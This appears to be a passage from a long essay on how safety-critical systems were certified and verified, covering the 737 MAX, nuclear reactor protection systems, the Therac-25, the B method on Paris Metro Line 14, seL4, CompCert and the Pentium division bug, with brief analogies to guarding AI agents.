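The worst recent failure of the certification process also involved a correction made in flight. Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines, mounted further forward than on earlier 737s, and at steep angles they tended to push the nose up further. Boeing countered this with a software filter called MCAS, which tilted part of the tail to bring the nose down when a sensor indicated that the angle was too steep. The aircraft had two of these sensors, a small vane on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one on any flight.

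In October 2018 the sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the pilots countered it more than twenty times before losing control. All 189 people on board died. In March 2019 a false reading set off MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, killing another 157 people.

Boeing's first design for MCAS would have been less dangerous. It acted only when a second measurement, of the forces on the aircraft, also showed an extreme manoeuvre, and it could move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees. Boeing later extended MCAS to slower flight, dropped the second condition and let it move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time. The company rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", which permitted a design that could fail because of one faulty sensor. A "catastrophic" rating would have ruled that design out.

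The rating depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would recognise the problem and react within about four seconds, using a procedure they already knew. US accident investigators later pointed out that Boeing's simulator tests reproduced the tail movement but not the other alarms that a false sensor reading would set off. The congressional committee that investigated the crashes reported that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012, and had found the outcome catastrophic.

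FAA guidance from 1988 already covered the danger. The FAA had told manufacturers to assume that any single component could fail, however unlikely, and to ensure that such a failure would not significantly reduce the crew's ability to cope. Bloomfield and Rushby call the crashes a typical though egregious case of poor requirements validation, because nobody had properly dealt with the likelihood and dangers of one faulty sensor.

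Outside inspection should have caught this, but the FAA had long delegated much of its certification work to manufacturers' employees, and it left the approval of MCAS largely to Boeing's own employees. The committee found that these employees had conflicts of interest and that important information about MCAS didn't reach the FAA. In a 2021 settlement, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training about the range of conditions in which MCAS could operate. A jury later acquitted the one who stood trial. The manuals didn't tell airline pilots that MCAS existed.

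After the first crash, an FAA analysis estimated that the MAX would have about fifteen more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet without a fix. The FAA reminded pilots of the procedure and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. After the second crash, US airlines couldn't fly it with passengers for about twenty months. The revised MCAS compares both sensors, acts only once for each event and leaves the pilots enough control to overcome it. Congress also passed a law after the crashes that called for more emphasis on documenting failures and how quickly pilots respond to them, and the FAA's 2024 guidance follows that instruction.

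Proving that the original software met its specification would not have prevented the crashes. An attempt to prove that no single false reading could keep forcing the nose down would have failed and exposed the flaw. But someone would first have had to think that property worth proving, and Boeing's hazard rating gave its engineers little reason to. An explicit world model would also have needed a figure for the pilots' reaction time, and Boeing's figure was wrong.

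### What else changed at the same time

Aircraft makers credit run-time checks more than any other technology. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) compares four generations of jets. Crashes in which a crew flies a working aircraft into the ground were 87% rarer in the third generation than in the second. Airbus attributes this to better navigation displays and to warnings of terrain ahead, which act as a filter but leave the correction to the crew. Fatal losses of control were 91% rarer in the fourth generation than in the third. Airbus credits computerised controls, which act as a guard by keeping the aircraft within safe limits even if the pilot's commands would exceed them.

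Airbus has an interest in this comparison, because its own aircraft made 79% of fourth-generation flights in 2025. Newer jets may also go disproportionately to airlines with better training and maintenance. Airbus leaves out the 787 that crashed in June 2025, killing 260 people, because investigators had not yet established the cause. At 0.04 fatal accidents per million flights, the newest generation would have fewer than one a year, so counting one more would noticeably raise the rate. Still, the types of accident that became less common were the ones the new systems were meant to prevent, so the systems probably contributed to the decline.

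Run-time checks can also hurt people. Boeing's list for 2025 includes two flights on which someone was seriously injured when the aircraft responded to a collision warning.

Other improvements did not involve software. Jet engines were far more reliable than the piston engines they replaced. From the 1980s, airlines trained crews to share information and taught junior pilots to challenge a captain's mistakes. The Flight Safety Foundation, an independent body founded in 1945, held the first formal course in accident investigation. Werfelman notes that it also created the first international system for reporting safety problems in confidence.

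A 1974 crash shows why reports of near misses matter. A TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after misunderstanding the same instructions. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no national system for warning pilots at other airlines. NASA began running one in 1976. When pilots can report near misses without fear of punishment, investigators can learn what a fatal accident would have taught them without anyone dying, but they still learn it only after something has gone wrong.

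Differences between countries are perhaps the best evidence that design is only part of the explanation. Barnett sorts countries into three groups by safety record. In 2018–22, the risk of death per boarding was about 1 in 80 million in each of the two safer groups and 36.5 times as high in the third, according to MIT News. Airlines worldwide buy many of the same models with the same certified software, so differences in software verification can hardly explain much of the gap. Training, maintenance and government oversight are more plausible causes. Poorer countries also tend to have older aircraft and less well-equipped airports, and grouping countries by safety record exaggerates the gap.

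Formal proof came into use too late to explain most of the improvement. Barnett's figures show the risk falling almost eightfold between 1968–77 and 1998–2007, when only a few aircraft carried formally verified software. The risk then fell another fivefold, and formal methods may have contributed something to that. Nobody can say how much, because engines, training, warning systems and oversight were all improving at the same time, and when a program works, nobody can tell which check kept it from failing. Butler and Finelli conclude that researchers can compare proof with other ways of making software reliable by experiment only at modest levels of reliability. At the level airliners need, the failures that would show which method is better are too rare to observe, so engineers have to choose by extrapolation or argument.

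## How nuclear plants came to trust their protection systems

Nuclear engineers have always relied on a filter, the reactor's protection system, which stops the chain reaction once something has started to go wrong. Over the decades, they changed how precisely they specified this filter, how they checked it, and how separate they kept it from the equipment it protects.

### A few measurements and one action

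A large reactor core contains tens of thousands of fuel rods, too many to monitor individually. The protection system instead measures a few quantities, such as the flow of neutrons (which shows the reactor's power) and the pressure, temperature and flow of the coolant. Each has a limit set short of the point where fuel damage would begin. When a measurement crosses its limit, the system trips the reactor, which means it drops neutron-absorbing rods into the core and stops the chain reaction within seconds.

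Bloomfield and Rushby compare these measurements to an animal's temperature, breathing and heart rate, which show whether it is well without anyone looking inside. The designers still need a detailed model of the core, but they use it in advance to work out limits within which the fuel will stay intact, so the protection system only has to enforce those limits. Some systems do more than compare readings with limits. The one at Sizewell B, a British plant, also calculates how close the fuel is to the point where a film of steam would stop the water from cooling it, according to Wilson's *Writing software to control Sizewell B Nuclear Power Station*.

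In a protection system, several channels measure the same quantities separately, and a shutdown requires agreement among enough of them. At Darlington, a Canadian plant, two of the three channels must signal for a shutdown. One faulty sensor therefore can't cause a shutdown or prevent one, whereas on the 737 MAX one could activate MCAS.

The protection system also has no part in running the plant. In *Inspection of Safety Critical Software*, Asmis explains why, drawing on his years as a Canadian nuclear regulator. A power station's controls are complex and can fail in too many ways to guard against one by one, but "fairly simple systems" can still contain the reactor or shut it down, provided they do nothing else.

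### The worst events a plant must survive

Shutting down is one layer of a reactor's defence in depth. Metal tubes seal in the fuel, a thick steel vessel or a set of pressure tubes holds the coolant, and in most designs a strong building encloses the reactor. Operators also prepare for accidents in which several of these layers fail.

No plant can withstand everything, so designers and the regulator agree on a *design basis*, the set of worst events that the plant must survive. Designers use it to decide how strong each layer must be. Bloomfield and Rushby's examples are the biggest object that might crash into the reactor building and the largest credible tsunami. A plant that survives the worst event of each kind should also survive the milder ones, so designers don't have to list them all.

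*The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998) describes the British rules for deciding which faults were credible enough to require protection. Designers had to provide protection against any initial fault expected to occur more than once in 100,000 years. They also had to analyse rarer sequences of events to prepare plans for managing an accident.

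The standard event is a broken pipe that lets the coolant escape. Asmis admits that real accidents almost never unfold as assumed, but says that defences built for the assumed accidents usually work well in real ones.

### Counting the ways to damage a core

A plant's design basis specifies which accidents it must survive, but not which are most likely to make it fail. In 1975 the Reactor Safety Study, led by Norman Rasmussen of MIT for the US government, tried to identify the latter for two American plants. It estimated that a core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. Its method became known as *probabilistic risk assessment*.

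The method relies on event trees, which start from one fault and branch at each safety system according to whether it works or fails. Fault trees, like those for the Minuteman missile, give the probability of each failure. EDF Energy describes the same combination in its safety report for the EPR, a much newer French-designed reactor.

Suppose a plant loses its normal cooling once every ten years. The primary protection system fails to shut the reactor down one time in 10,000, and when it does fail, a simpler backup also fails one time in 100. The emergency cooling, which the reactor needs even after it has shut down, fails one time in 10,000.

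| Primary shutdown | Backup shutdown | Emergency cooling | Result | Roughly how often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Not needed | Works | Safe | Once in 10 years |
| Works | Not needed | Fails | Core damage | Once in 100,000 years |
| Fails | Works | Works | Safe | Once in 100,000 years |
| Fails | Works | Fails | Core damage | Once in a billion years |
| Fails | Fails | Makes no difference | Core damage | Once in 10 million years |

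Almost all the risk comes from the second row. The owner of this plant should spend money on better pumps before buying a third way to shut the reactor down.

The Reactor Safety Study found that small leaks, ordinary disturbances and human mistakes contributed more to the risk than the sudden break of a very large pipe, which had worried designers most. An official review in 1978 approved of the method but concluded that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. In January 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary.

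Two months later, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the pumps feeding the steam generators stopped. The protection system correctly shut the reactor down within seconds, but a relief valve had stuck open and was letting coolant escape. A light in the control room showed only whether the valve had received the signal to close, much as the door circuit on the Essex train monitored a rod rather than the door. The operators believed the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. The containment building kept in most of the radioactive material.

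The accident combined a small leak with human error, which made the study look much better. In 1988 the commission asked every American operator to search its plant for weaknesses that could lead to a severe accident, and most used probabilistic risk assessment. In 1995 it adopted a policy of using such assessments more widely to supplement the design basis and defence in depth. This is sensible, because an incomplete list of accidents can still show where a plant is weak, but not how safe it is.

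### Darlington's fifty binders

For decades, protection systems used relays and simple electronics, which engineers knew how to assess. In the 1980s the utility Ontario Hydro built the Darlington plant with two shutdown systems that both made their decisions in software, the first in Canada to do so. One drops 32 rods into the core, and the other injects a liquid that absorbs neutrons. The two systems used different computers and programming languages.

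Asmis explains why software worried regulators. If a containment building withstands 1.15 times its design pressure in a test, engineers can be confident that it will withstand every lower pressure too. They can't draw the same kind of conclusion about software, because a program can pass two tests with nearly identical inputs and fail on an input between them.

In 1982 the regulator told Ontario Hydro that it did not object to computers in principle. By 1987 it could no longer tell whether the software met its requirements, and it hired the computer scientist David Parnas as an adviser. Parnas wanted the software rewritten so that others could review it. Ontario Hydro refused, arguing that the existing program had a good record and that a new one might introduce new mistakes. In 1989 the two sides agreed to check the existing program mathematically instead. *An International Survey of Industrial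 Applications of Formal Methods* (Craigen, Gerhart and Ralston, 1993) describes the dispute, drawing on interviews with both sides.

*Software Certification Experience in the Canadian Nuclear Industry* (Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum, 2011) describes how three groups of engineers checked the software in shutdown systems. The first wrote tables specifying precisely what each system had to do. The second worked backwards from the program to produce tables of what each piece of code actually did. The third compared the two sets of tables and investigated every difference.

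A small table from a later version of the system, published by Wassyng and Lawford, in *Lessons Learned from a Successful Implementation of Formal Methods*, shows the style. Two buttons let the operators request or cancel a special limit on the reactor's power:

| "On" button | "Off" button | Special limit |
|---|---|---|
| Not pressed | Not pressed | No change |
| Not pressed | Pressed | Cancelled |
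| Pressed | Not pressed | Requested |
| Pressed | Pressed | Requested |

Exactly one row must apply in every situation. A description in English could easily leave out the case in the last row, but a gap in a table is obvious. A more detailed table in the same specification covers stuck buttons, which it treats as requests.

The mathematics also keeps the world apart from the readings. Let M stand for the true quantities in the plant, such as pressure. The sensors turn these into inputs (IN), the software turns inputs into outputs (SOF), and other equipment turns outputs into actions (OUT). If REQ is the action that safety requires, the engineers need to show, within stated tolerances, that

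OUT(SOF(IN(M))) = REQ(M).

A perfect program can't make this true if the sensors behave differently from the description in IN.

The checking at Darlington took about 35 person-years. Specifications, code and proofs filled 25 three-inch binders for each shutdown system, although the first system had only about 2,500 lines of working code. Craigen and colleagues put the cost of the computers and software at 16 million Canadian dollars, a quarter of it for the checking. Ontario Hydro had expected to save one million dollars by using computers, but the shutdown systems delayed the licence by at least two or three months, and perhaps as much as a year, and each month of delay cost 20 million dollars in interest.

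Some of that cost probably had other causes, since Parnas noted that vibration and faulty bearings had also delayed the plant. It is also unclear how much the spending improved safety. Parnas said that the review had found a major error, caused by an ambiguous document, which earlier tests and reviews had missed. The engineers at Ontario Hydro thought that their software had been good enough all along and that they had needed the mathematics only to get the licence, but Craigen and colleagues report that the team changed the code in a few places where safety was at stake. A separate fault-tree analysis of the software, which Leveson had recommended, found no error that could have created a hazard but still led to 42 changes.

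The regulator allowed full power in February 1990, but called the software unsuitable for the long term and told Ontario Hydro to redesign it. Wassyng and colleagues conclude that checking a program after it is finished is much harder than it needs to be. For the new version, engineers wrote requirements, design and code so that they could check each against the one before. Lawford and Wassyng add that a theorem prover, a program that checks proofs, verified most of the design's functions. The regulator could then closely examine one slice of the finished system, which the developers couldn't predict, instead of having to go through everything.

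### What failure rate would regulators believe?

Britain's regulator faced the same problem at Sizewell B, but the plant's design included a backup. A minister told Parliament that a computer-based primary system would protect against all faults and a secondary system without computers would protect against the more likely ones (Hansard, 1989). The regulator still refused to let the primary system operate without an acceptable safety case. According to Hansard's *Sizewell B*, it wanted evidence of excellent production, an independent assessment of the design, and thorough testing.

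The operator's evidence included analysis and tests. *The Rigorous Retrospective Static Analysis of the Sizewell ‘B’ Primary Protection System* (Ward, 1993) reported on the analysis, which used a tool called MALPAS to examine the code without running it. *Dynamic testing of the primary protection system [at Sizewell B]* (Tooley and Stokes, 1992) described a programme that fed signals to a representative set of the real equipment. Littlewood and colleagues considered the whole exercise very expensive for the modest reliability that the regulator accepted.

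The regulator later put a figure on how much anyone could claim. ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2008), a guide for inspectors at what is now the Office for Nuclear Regulation, allows at best one failure in 10,000 demands for a computer-based safety system. A demand is an occasion on which the plant needs the system to act. The guide suggests about 50,000 tests without a failure to support the claim with 99% confidence. The formula used earlier for aircraft software gives nearly the same number:

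−ln(0.01) / 10⁻⁴ ≈ 46,000.

This much testing is feasible, unlike 4.6 billion hours of flight testing. If a plant needs its protection system once a year, one failure in 10,000 demands means one in about 88 million hours, only about eleven times the rate allowed for an airliner's catastrophic failures. Testers don't have to wait out those hours, because they can simulate the demands one after another. A protection system that acts rarely and briefly is therefore much easier to test than a controller that works all the time. The result still depends on how well the simulated emergencies resemble real ones.

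If the independent checkers find many errors, ONR expects the operator to work out what went wrong in production, look for similar errors elsewhere, and then repeat the checks on the corrected software. This rules out the fly-fix-fly approach of repairing only the errors that were found.

ONR's guide also says that where a plant needs two different safety systems and one uses a computer, the other ideally should not. The event tree shows why. With a backup, the core suffers damage about once in 99,000 years. If the primary software is ten times worse than its makers believe, that figure falls only to once in 91,000 years, because the backup catches most of the failures. Without a backup, the same mistake would lower the figure from once in 50,000 years to once in 9,100. Nobody can measure the reliability of complex software very precisely, so it helps if the plant's safety doesn't depend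 much on its exact value. Littlewood and colleagues recommend this kind of calculation, and suggest that only an extremely simple backup, perhaps with fixed wiring, can plausibly be free of certain design errors.

### The EPR and its connected computers

The designers of the EPR relied more heavily on computers. In November 2009 the nuclear regulators of Finland, France and Britain jointly objected to its control systems. The computers that ran the plant had so many complex connections to those that protected it that the regulators doubted the two were independent. A protection system has to work when the control system fails, and it may not if a fault can spread from one to the other.

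The three regulators objected that the EPR's design made it too hard to show that one fault could not disable both systems. They had not shown that the software contained a dangerous error. The companies had to separate the systems more clearly, and the British design gained a backup safety system that uses no computers. The Finnish plant also has a hardwired backup.

The software still needed checking, even with the simpler backup. In 2020 Modern Power Systems' *Atkins to verify Hinkley Point C protection software* reported that the engineering firm Atkins would use MALPAS to check the protection software of Britain's two EPRs, which would be the tool's largest formal proof yet. Regulators thus came to want both a mathematical analysis of the complex system and a simple backup in case the analysis missed something.

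### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9 earthquake shook the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. The three operating reactors shut down automatically, as designed. The earthquake cut the plant off from the grid, and emergency diesel generators started.

A reactor remains dangerous after it shuts down because the materials left by the chain reaction keep giving off heat. TU Dortmund's *Fallstudien* (2024) puts this heat at about 5% of the reactor's thermal power at first, which would be 174 megawatts at Sizewell B. Most of the pumps that carry the heat away need electricity.

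The plant's owner, TEPCO, had prepared for a tsunami of about six metres. The one that arrived some fifty minutes after the earthquake was more than twice as high. It flooded generators and switchgear, and over the next few days the cores of the three reactors that had been running melted. More than 100,000 people had to leave their homes. An air-cooled generator in a separate building kept working and saved reactors 5 and 6.

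The event tree multiplies the failure probabilities because it treats the failures as independent. A tsunami that disables all the emergency cooling at once therefore needs its own row in the table. If such a wave came once in 1,000 years, core damage would be about a hundred times more frequent than the table shows, however reliable each pump was. Proving the shutdown software correct would not have helped, because the shutdown worked. ONR counts supporting services as part of a safety system whenever their failure could stop it from doing its job. By this definition, the generator basements were part of the cooling system, and a safety case for the cooling had to cover floods.

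The wave was outside the design basis, but in 2008 TEPCO's own engineers had calculated that a large earthquake off the coast could send a wave of more than 15 metres over the site. The company treated the result as hypothetical and asked for more research. A better method of finding hazards would not have helped much, because the company already had this estimate and did not act on it.

By 2011, power reactors worldwide had run for roughly 14,500 reactor-years, and at least five had suffered a severe meltdown, including one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is about one in 3,000 reactor-years, some seven times Rasmussen's estimate. The comparison is rough, because Rasmussen studied only two American plants and a single tsunami caused all three Fukushima meltdowns. But those three also show the kind of failure his estimate is most likely to miss, in which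 one event disables several safety systems at once.

Operators now have to keep checking whether the design basis is still right, which is evidently hard to sustain. ONR (2025) found the latest periodic safety review of Sizewell B adequate in 12 of its 15 assessments, including all those on engineering. However, the operator had not re-examined the safety cases for hazards as thoroughly as good practice required.

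### Why a small boundary helps

A reactor's protection system can be strong because overheating in the core almost always changes something that instruments measure, and because the system has one simple response, shutting the reactor down, that is nearly always safer than continuing to run. Both facts hold regardless of who or what is running the plant. Dalrymple's gatekeeper is also meant to be independent of the AI it checks.

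A chatbot has no equivalent of a reactor's coolant pressure, because nobody knows of a few measurements that stay within limits whenever its answers are harmless. Some users also try to get past its filters. An AI agent that spends money or operates machines is closer to a reactor, because a guard can measure a payment or a valve position.

Engineers made protection systems easier to trust by keeping them separate from control systems, limiting what they had to do, and, at Darlington, rewriting the software so that others could check it. Bloomfield and Rushby describe this as designing systems so that people can model them, or constraining the world to match the model. Builders of AI agents could do the same by making every dangerous action pass through a few channels that a simple protection system can measure and close.

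## What proof has done for software and railways

Ontario Hydro gave the reactors at Darlington a second shutdown system in case the first failed. AECL, the Canadian company that developed that type of reactor, also made radiation machines for treating cancer, and it removed the backup safety systems from one model.

### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 treated tumours either with a beam of electrons or with X-rays, which it made by firing electrons at a metal target. Making X-rays required a current about a hundred times higher. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path, so the main hazard was a high current with no target in place. According to Computing Cases' *System Safety*, the software on earlier models only made the machine more convenient to operate, and hardware interlocks blocked dangerous settings. On the Therac-25, the manufacturer, AECL, removed many of the interlocks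 and left the checking to software.

Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave massive overdoses to six patients, some of whom died. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes two programming errors behind the overdoses. In Tyler, Texas, an operator corrected a mistyped treatment so quickly that the software missed part of the change. The other error led to an overdose in Yakima, Washington. The software checked the turntable's position only when a certain variable was above zero. The program added one to the variable on every pass to keep it above zero, but the variable could hold nothing higher than 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the software skipped the check. An operator happened to press a button at that moment, and the beam came on with no target in place.

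The older Therac-20 contained the same error as the Therac-25 in Tyler, but its hardware interlocks limited the consequences. Accident records rarely offer such a clean comparison, in which two machines share an error and the overdoses occur on the one without those interlocks.

The accidents also support writing down in advance what must never happen. "No high current unless the target is in place" is a precise rule. An attempt to prove that the software obeyed it would have failed at the 256th pass, even though the machines had run for thousands of hours in factories and hospitals without an accident. Leveson has said that formal verification would have prevented none of the software-related accidents she has seen, but the Therac-25 looks like an exception. Leveson and Turner called it unusual because coding errors played a part. As with the 737 MAX, someone would still have had to think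 of the rule, and AECL's first safety analysis left out the software.

AECL dealt with the Therac-25 accidents one fault at a time. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, it blamed a small switch, though its engineers could find nothing wrong with it, and claimed that the repair had made the machine safer by five orders of magnitude. More overdoses followed. In February 1987 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rejected a plan that relied too heavily on software corrections and demanded a hardware interlock on the turntable. AECL also added a circuit that stops the beam after a single pulse if the radiation is too strong. An FDA official wrote afterwards that nobody could be sure every software error had been found, but that the new safety features would prevent another catastrophe. Looking back after thirty years, Leveson found in *The Therac-25* that software often controls the hardware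 backups engineers still use.

### Proofs that nobody reads

Computer scientists had been working on proofs about programs since long before these accidents. In 1969 Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, proposed to reason about programs from axioms, as Euclid had reasoned about geometry. A statement in Tony Hoare's logic has three parts: a condition that holds before a piece of program runs, the piece of program, and a condition that holds afterwards. For the heated tank, where one burst adds up to 2 °C to the temperature T, the worst case reads

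{T + 2 < 50}  T := T + 2  {T < 50}.

The middle part means "replace T with T + 2". Hoare's rule works backwards from the condition wanted at the end, T < 50, by putting T + 2 wherever T appears. The result, T + 2 < 50, is the condition needed at the start, and it is the same test that the tank's verifier applies before it permits a burst. Another rule handles repetition with an invariant, as in the proof about the train doors. By chaining such steps, a programmer can prove things about a whole program. Vardi, in *Program Verification*, quotes Hoare's hope that proofs about the program, the compiler and the hardware would give people "a confidence limited only by the reliability of the electronics".

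Ten years later De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, argued that the project was bound to fail. A published proof, they wrote, doesn't convince mathematicians until their colleagues have read it, retold it, used the result and connected it with other work. Even with such scrutiny, the flaw in Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map went unnoticed for eleven years, until Heawood found it. De Millo and colleagues imagined a 300-line program with a 20,000-line proof. Nobody would read such a proof or explain it to a friend, so it would never get the scrutiny that makes mathematics reliable.

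De Millo and colleagues had other objections. Real specifications are huge and change all the time (the payroll of the French national railway involved more than 3,000 pay rates), and altering one line of a program may mean starting the proof again. Somebody also has to turn informal requirements into a formal specification, and no proof covers that step. Finally, they worried that proofs would make designers overconfident. People who are sure that a system can't fail remove its protections, so when it does fail, it fails badly. They called this the Titanic effect, and pointed to the designers of the programming language Euclid, who had made no special provision for run-time errors because they expected every program to come with a proof. AECL removed its interlocks out of much the same confidence, although it had no proof.

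According to the blog Computational Complexity (2021), the attack reduced funding for program verification and discouraged students from entering the field. Leslie Lamport answered it in a *Letter to the Editor*. He thought it made excellent observations but offered a false choice between sensible engineering with no verification and an unrealistic faith in proof. Only the most naive advocates held that faith, he thought, though he admitted there were quite a few of them.

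The argument about readers has not held up well. A computer can check a long proof that would bore a human reader, and Vardi points out that people can then focus on checking the small logical core of the proof checker. De Millo and colleagues also wrongly predicted that no program of real-life size and complexity would ever pass a verifier. Their objections about specifications have held up much better, because a proof checker cannot determine whether a specification matches what its users intended.

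### Why software worked without proof

Hoare later wondered why so little had gone wrong. *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?* (1996) cites an analysis that linked several thousand deaths to computers but only ten or so to software errors, mostly in radiation treatment. Telephone exchanges ran on tens of millions of lines of code and took thousands of updates a year, though hardly anyone had proved any of the code correct.

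Hoare's explanation was mostly ordinary engineering. Managers had experienced designers review a specification before anyone wrote code. When a test failed, good companies looked for the cause in their methods. Programmers also built in far more protection than they expected to need, as bridge builders do. In telephone exchanges, for example, separate programs searched the system's records and reset anything implausible. In one kind of system, these filters lengthened the time between crashes from hours to months. Hoare would not recommend them for air traffic control, where losing an occasional record matters more.

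Even correcting errors one by one worked better than it should have. Hoare compares errors to mosquitoes, some of which bite at once while others hardly ever bite. Early users soon meet the errors that bite. Suppose that after this people find 100 new errors a year, each so obscure that it would not turn up again for 5,000 years. The program must then contain about

100 × 5,000 = 500,000 errors.

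A thousand years of corrections would remove only a fifth of them, but users can live quite comfortably with the rest.

Proof has helped software indirectly. Researchers used it to find out which ways of writing programs were easiest to reason about, and programmers then adopted them without proving anything. One result is the type system, which lets a compiler reject a program that might put a value of the wrong kind into a variable.

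This is strong evidence, coming from a founder of the field, that proof isn't what made most software dependable. But the count of deaths may be too low. Leveson and Turner note that people can always blame a software error on a passing hardware fault, as AECL did in Hamilton. The mosquito argument also holds only if nobody is looking for the obscure errors, and an attacker may need to find only one of the half a million. In *Retrospective* (2009), Hoare wrote that he had expected a fatal accident to persuade software companies to take up verification, but that hackers had persuaded them instead. He also wrote that his basic mistake was to set proof against testing, since engineers need both.

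### A proof about a guard

The first big industrial success was SACEM, a computer system to protect trains on a busy line across Paris. Work on it began in 1977. Bonvoisin (2017), in *25 years of Formal Methods at RATP*, recalls that the city's transport operator, RATP, became worried about the system's more than 60,000 lines of software. Engineers wrote a formal model of the finished code, much as engineers did at Darlington, and found about 20 unsafe scenarios. They corrected these before trains began to rely on the software in 1989.

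For the driverless Line 14, which opened in October 1998, RATP wanted its suppliers to develop the proof alongside the program, so they used the *B method*. A programmer starts with an abstract description of what the software may do and adds detail in steps until the description becomes a program. At each step, a tool lists *proof obligations*, the statements that somebody must prove to show that the new version does nothing the previous one ruled out.

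A simplified braking rule shows how this works. A train moving at speed v, with brakes that can slow it by at least b, needs a distance of v²/2b to stop. If the next obstacle is at distance d, the software must apply the brakes whenever

v²/2b ≥ d.

The abstract version doesn't specify when the software should leave the brakes off, so it permits a cautious program that brakes early. Suppose the programmer stores speeds as whole numbers. The train is moving at 20.9 metres per second, b is 1 metre per second per second, and the obstacle is 215 metres away. The train needs about 218 metres to stop, so it must brake now. Rounding the speed down to 20 gives a stopping distance of 200 metres, so the program doesn't brake, and its proof obligation can't be proved. Rounding up to 21 gives 220.5 metres, so the program brakes. The programmer can find the rounding mistake this way before anyone runs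 the program, and the obligation covers every speed and distance at once.

Lecomte, Deharbe and colleagues report in *Applying a Formal Method in Industry* (2020) that the Line 14 software had 110,000 lines of B, which a tool translated into 86,000 lines of the programming language Ada. They say nobody found a bug after the proof was complete, either in testing or in two decades of service. They work for ClearSy, which develops the main tool for B, so they have an interest in B's success. But RATP kept promoting formal methods and buying systems built with B.

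The proof itself took surprisingly little work. *Formal methods scalability, some real-world figures*, a post to a system safety mailing list, reports 27,800 proof obligations, of which the tool proved all but 8.1% automatically. People proved the remaining 2,250 or so in 7.1 person-months, or about 16 per person per working day. This excludes the time spent writing the models.

The proved software keeps the train within safe limits but does not do the ordinary driving. Bonvoisin distinguishes the "vital" software, which works out how far and how fast a train may safely go, from the automatic driver's stopping target, which is not vital. Lecomte and colleagues describe the main job of such on-board safety software as applying the emergency brake when a train goes too fast. One of the best-known successes of formal proof is therefore a proof about a safety filter. In a typical system of this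 type, about 45,000 lines of proved code run alongside 110,000 handwritten lines that are not safety-critical.

A correct program will still brake in the wrong place if its map of the track is wrong. People used to check this data by hand, comparing some 100,000 items with 1,000 rules, which usually took more than six months. In 2003 engineers began writing the rules in B's mathematical notation, and a computer can now check the data in minutes.

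Leuschel (2024) notes in *Programming in B* that Siemens adapted the Paris Line 14 product for many other metros, and that about 100 lines use a rival system from Alstom, also written with B. The European standard for railway software recommends formal methods for the most critical functions. *Software is infrastructure* (2025) cites a European project that projected, for one case, savings of about five times the cost of formal methods. In 2024 Siemens replaced the original system on Line 14 as part of a modernisation, according to *Siemens Mobility completes modernisation of Paris Metro Line 14 extension* (CiTTi Magazine, 2024).

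Yet B has hardly spread beyond railways. In the experience of Lecomte and colleagues, companies use formal methods only if a standard or a customer insists, or if the methods make a task about ten times faster. Even RATP gave up on B for interlocking, the equipment that prevents conflicting train movements. Signalling engineers found B too far from their own skills, and none of the suppliers used it. RATP turned to *model checking*, in which a computer searches the possible states of a system, as a person could do by hand for the twelve cases of the train doors.

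### An operating system, a compiler and a chip

A kernel is the part of an operating system that controls what every other program on a computer may access. In 2009 an Australian team finished proving that the code of a small kernel called seL4 meets its specification. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, reports that verifying its 8,700 lines of C took 200,000 lines of proof and 20 person-years, or about half a working day for each line of code. Klein and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, reported that earlier testing and use had found 16 defects in the C code, and that verification found another 144.

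The proof rested on assumptions, including that the compiler worked correctly. A compiler translates a program into machine instructions, and an error in it can make a correct program misbehave. Xavier Leroy and colleagues wrote a C compiler, CompCert, with a proof that the translated program behaves as the original program specifies. Leroy estimated that the work took about three person-years and 42,000 lines, only about a seventh of which were the compiler's own algorithms.

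In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang and colleagues tested CompCert alongside ordinary compilers. They generated random programs, compiled each with several compilers, and looked for results that disagreed. They found more than 325 previously unknown bugs across the compilers. CompCert had some, but in parts that its proof didn't cover, such as the stage that first reads the program. After its developers fixed those, about six years of processor time spent on testing found no further case of CompCert translating a program wrongly. The other compilers all had errors in their middle stages, which are the stages CompCert's proof covers in its own code. This is better evidence for proof than any accident record, because outsiders applied the same tests to software with and without a proof.

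| Software | What people proved | Size of the program | Human effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line 14 | The code follows its abstract safety models | 86,000 lines | 7 person-months, for the interactive proofs alone |
| seL4 | The kernel follows its specification | 8,700 lines | 20 person-years |
| CompCert | The translation behaves as the original program prescribes | About 6,000 lines | 3 person-years, including writing the compiler |

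The Line 14 figure leaves out most of the work, and train software is easier to reason about than a kernel, so the table doesn't show that B is hundreds of times more efficient. Train software repeats one cycle of calculations on whole numbers, yes-or-no values and tables, whereas a kernel has to manage raw memory for untrusted programs.

Chip makers turned to proof after an expensive mistake. In 1994 a mathematician discovered that Intel's Pentium processor sometimes divided wrongly, because five entries were missing from a table inside the chip. For 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727 it gave 1.33374 instead of 1.33382. Intel set aside $475 million, mostly to replace the processors. Testers could not have tried every division, since the fractional digits of two standard numbers alone allow about 2¹⁰⁴ pairs. Checking random divisions on a finished Pentium would probably have exposed this error within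 hours, because the chip could do over a million a second and Intel estimated that one in nine billion was wrong. But before manufacture engineers have only much slower simulations, and after it, fixing an error means making new chips.

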